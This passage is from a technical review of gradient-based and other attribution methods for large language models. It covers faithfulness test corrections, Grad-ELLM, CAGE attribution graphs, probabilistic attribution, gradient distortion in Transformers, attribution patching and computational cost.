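$$\text{keep} = \frac{\max(0,\, D_0 - D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0}, \qquad \text{removal} = \frac{D_{\text{removal}}}{D_0}$$

and higher is better for both.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* points out that a method with higher average scores keeps more of the text in the keep test and removes more of it in the removal test, which can improve its result on either test without a better choice of tokens. On IMDb film reviews with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, random scores kept 80 words on average, while the three gradient methods tested (vanilla gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients) kept 18 to 21. Random scores also did better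 on the keep test, with a result of 0.132 compared with 0.086 to 0.089 for the gradient methods.

The correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, which does not change the ranking, and picks $\alpha$ so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Suppose method A gives three tokens scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and method B gives them the squares of those scores, 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. Without the correction, A keeps half the text on average and B only 36%. With a target of $\pi = 0.5$, the correction leaves A's scores unchanged and raises B's to the power 0.5, so both methods keep each token with the same probability. The paper repeats this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and reports the area under the resulting curve.

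The correction equalises the expected number of tokens kept, but the test still replaces embeddings with zeros. It also requires scores between 0 and 1, so signed scores must first be converted to absolute values or shifted upwards. Taking absolute values makes a word that counts against the prediction look important, while shifting the scores makes it look unimportant.

### Grad-ELLM and the corrected results

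The same paper introduces Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention. In each attention block, the output at the last position is a sum of value vectors, one for each token, weighted by attention. Grad-ELLM takes the gradient of the next token's logit with respect to that output and computes token $i$'s score as

$$H_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\lambda_i \sum_c w_c\, v_{ic}\Big)$$

where $w_c$ is entry $c$ of the gradient, $v_{ic}$ is entry $c$ of the token's value vector, and $\lambda_i$ is its attention weight. It then adds up the scores over several layers. Apart from the ReLU, this is gradient times input applied inside the model. Grad-ELLM also replaces the usual softmax weights with attention scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which spreads the scores over more tokens.

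These are the corrected results for Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion), averaged over two sets of film reviews, a set of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ, and two text-generation tasks:

| Scores | Llama, keep | Llama, removal | Mistral, keep | Mistral, removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 0.500 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.490 |
| Gradient times input | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.493 |
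| Integrated Gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.458 | 0.499 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.454 | 0.520 |
| Random | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.499 |

The three older gradient methods are almost tied. They clearly beat random scores on the keep test, but none of them does on Mistral's removal test. The results are similar for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, where the removal scores are 0.385 for the vanilla gradient, 0.377 for random scores, 0.372 for gradient times input and 0.366 for Integrated Gradients.

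Grad-ELLM has the best average on the removal test for all three models. But on the smaller Llama, this lead comes entirely from BoolQ, where it scored 2.398. Values above 1 mean that removing some tokens disturbed the prediction more than removing all of them. Averaged over the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM scored 0.550, below the 0.567 for raw attention weights. Grad-ELLM also ran with whichever number of layers worked best for each dataset and model, while the older methods mostly ran with default settings. Integrated Gradients used 16 steps, which may be too few.

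Another version of the test freezes the attention weights at their values for the original text, so the model can't redirect its attention when tokens are removed. With frozen attention, Grad-ELLM averages 0.500 on the smaller Llama's removal test, below the vanilla gradient (0.516) and gradient times input (0.523). The ranking of the methods therefore depends partly on whether the test lets the model adjust its attention after tokens are removed.

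Ordinary deletion ranks the methods differently again. The paper's test removes tokens in steps of 5% and records how often the predicted label flips. Gradient times input does slightly better than the vanilla gradient and Integrated Gradients on both smaller models. For Llama, the areas under the flip-rate curve (higher is better) are 0.265 for gradient times input, 0.246 for the vanilla gradient, 0.245 for Integrated Gradients and 0.231 for random scores.

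### Following the reasoning back to the prompt

When a model reasons in several steps before it answers, the answer may depend on a fact in the prompt only through a sentence the model generated along the way. A saliency map of the answer gives that sentence a high score and the fact a low one, and many methods discard the scores of generated text. The method in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) instead passes the generated sentence's score back to the prompt.

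Their method, CAGE, works with any saliency method. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the scores behind each generated sentence so that they add up to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of these shares, the total influence along all routes is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

Suppose 0.8 of the credit for an answer goes to a reasoning sentence and 0.2 goes to fact 2 in the prompt. Of the credit for the reasoning sentence, 0.9 goes to fact 1 and 0.1 to fact 2. A direct map gives fact 1 no credit. CAGE gives fact 1 $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$ and fact 2 $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.28$. Discarding negative scores keeps these sums stable but hides any sentence that worked against the answer.

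Walker and Ewetz tested Integrated Gradients with 20 steps, but neither of the other two gradient methods, in their main comparison. They deleted whole sentences of the prompt by replacing them with end-of-text tokens. The areas under the deletion curve on MorehopQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning, were as follows (lower is better):

| Method | Llama 3 8B, direct | Llama 3 8B, CAGE | Qwen 3 8B, direct | Qwen 3 8B, CAGE |
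|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.474 | 0.412 | 0.395 | 0.361 |
| Removing one sentence at a time | 0.341 | 0.307 | 0.305 | 0.230 |

CAGE improved both methods, as well as the other three that Walker and Ewetz tried with it. They have an interest in that result, but its consistency across four models and three datasets is encouraging. The gap between the rows is harder to interpret, because a method that works by deletion is bound to do well on a deletion test. Their sentence-removal method replaces a sentence with end-of-text tokens and measures the fall in the output's log-probability, which is almost the same operation as the test itself.

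Their other test did not have this bias. They inserted irrelevant sentences into arithmetic problems and measured whether a map spread its credit fairly evenly over the relevant ones. Before CAGE was applied, Integrated Gradients beat sentence removal on three of the four models, for instance by 0.582 to 0.230 on the larger Qwen. But on the same problems and model, sentence removal did slightly better in the deletion test, with an area of 0.195 against 0.204. The even-credit test has its own bias, because a model may rely on one relevant sentence more than another.

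### Replacing a token with what might have stood there

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid unnatural text in computing their scores. For a prompt $p$ and a response $r$, they compare the probability of the response given the full prompt with its probability when the token at position $\mu$ is unknown:

$$A_\mu = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_{p'} P(r \mid p')\, B(p')}$$

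The sum runs over every vocabulary entry that could fill position $\mu$, and $p'$ is the prompt with that entry in place. The weight $B(p')$ is the probability that the model itself assigns to the entry given the rest of the prompt, including the words after it.

For example, suppose the model assigns probability 0.4 each to "companies" and "firms" as the second word of our sentence, and 0.2 to "trader". The probability of "are" is 0.6 after either plural and 0.1 after "trader". The average is 0.5, so "companies" scores only $\log(0.6/0.5) = 0.18$. The plural matters a great deal, but its score is low because the rest of the sentence already makes a plural likely. A low score can therefore mean that the context makes the token predictable, even if the model uses it.

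Shilpika and colleagues compared their method with gradient times input, a gradient version of SHAP that averages over several inputs, and three methods that change the text. On six models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, their method was usually better than the others or close to them in tests that included deletion, which they did by replacing tokens. Here again a method's inventors ran the test, and they used only seven prompts, too few to rank the methods reliably.

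All four papers leave SmoothGrad out of their main comparisons, so they can't show whether its good results on Ding and Koehn's small Transformers hold for current models.

### Why Transformers distort gradients

Gradient times input should divide a score among the tokens, but two parts of a Transformer prevent the shares from adding up to the score. One is the step that rescales vectors to a standard size. Suppose the vector $h = (3, 4)$ is divided by its length, 5, and the score is the first coordinate of the result, 0.6. The gradient is (0.128, −0.096), and multiplying it by $h$ gives shares of 0.384 and −0.384. They sum to zero because lengthening the whole vector doesn't change the score. Llama and similar models rescale their final vector just before computing the logits, so the dot product of that vector with its gradient is also practically zero, however large the logit.

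Attention causes the opposite problem. It multiplies an attention weight by a value vector, and both depend on the input, so gradient times input counts their product twice. The softmax inside attention also saturates when one token already receives nearly all the attention, so a small change in the attention scores has almost no effect.

AttnLRP, a form of relevance propagation for Transformers, changes the backward pass without changing the model's predictions. It treats the length in the rescaling step as a constant, so the gradient in the example becomes (0.2, 0) and the shares become 0.6 and 0. It also splits the credit in the attention product equally between the two factors. These changes keep the sum of the shares much closer to the score from layer to layer, and the method still takes about one forward and one backward pass.

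But these shares no longer measure sensitivity. If the second coordinate of $h$ rises from 4 to 5, the score falls from 0.60 to 0.51. The ordinary gradient predicts a fall of about that size, and the modified one predicts none. The modified scores also violate implementation invariance, because they depend on how the network arranges its computation.

### The same problem inside the model

Researchers often use activation patching to find which internal components produce a prediction. They run the model on two prompts, such as one with "companies" and one with "company", copy a component's activation from the second run into the first, and measure the change in the target score. Each component is tested in a separate run, so testing all attention heads in a model with 32 layers of 32 heads takes 1,024 runs.

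Attribution patching estimates all these changes at once. If $a$ is the activation in the first run and $a'$ the one in the second, then

$$S(a') - S(a) \approx (a' - a) \cdot \nabla_a S$$

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together. With $a' = 0$, it is gradient times input with the sign reversed, applied to an activation instead of an embedding. Saturation affects it in the same way.

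One remedy is to average the gradient along the line from $a'$ to $a$, as Integrated Gradients does. Choosing a baseline is easier here than for embeddings because the second prompt supplies a natural one, but the points between the two activations may still be unlike any that the model produces. RelP keeps the single backward pass and replaces the gradient with coefficients from relevance propagation rules, so it has the advantages and drawbacks of those rules.

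### What a long prompt costs

For one output token and a prompt of 4,000 tokens, the methods need the following numbers of passes:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient or gradient times input | 1 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad, 50 copies | 50 | 50 |
| Integrated Gradients, 100 steps and completeness check | 101 | 100 |
| Removing one token at a time | 4,001 | 0 |
| Removing one of 150 sentences at a time | 151 | 0 |
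| Probabilistic Attribution, 100,000 vocabulary entries | 400 million | 0 |

Shilpika and colleagues suggest summing over only the most likely replacements, which would greatly reduce the last figure. Checking a map with a deletion test in steps of 5% adds about 20 forward passes.

A backward pass need not take longer than a forward pass if the software doesn't compute gradients for the model's weights. In one example from *Jacobian Scopes*, the forward pass took 0.069 seconds and the backward pass 0.027. The backward pass needs more memory, because the software must store intermediate results from every layer. With long prompts, this often limits how many noisy copies or path points fit into one batch.

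*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* reports the time each method took per text on film reviews with the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The vanilla gradient took 0.63 seconds, Integrated Gradients with 16 steps took 6.45 seconds, and Value Zeroing, which zeroes one token's internal vectors at a time, took 45.2 seconds. Because working token by token is slow, a more practical way to check a gradient map for a prompt of several thousand tokens is to remove whole sentences first, then single tokens within the few sentences that matter.
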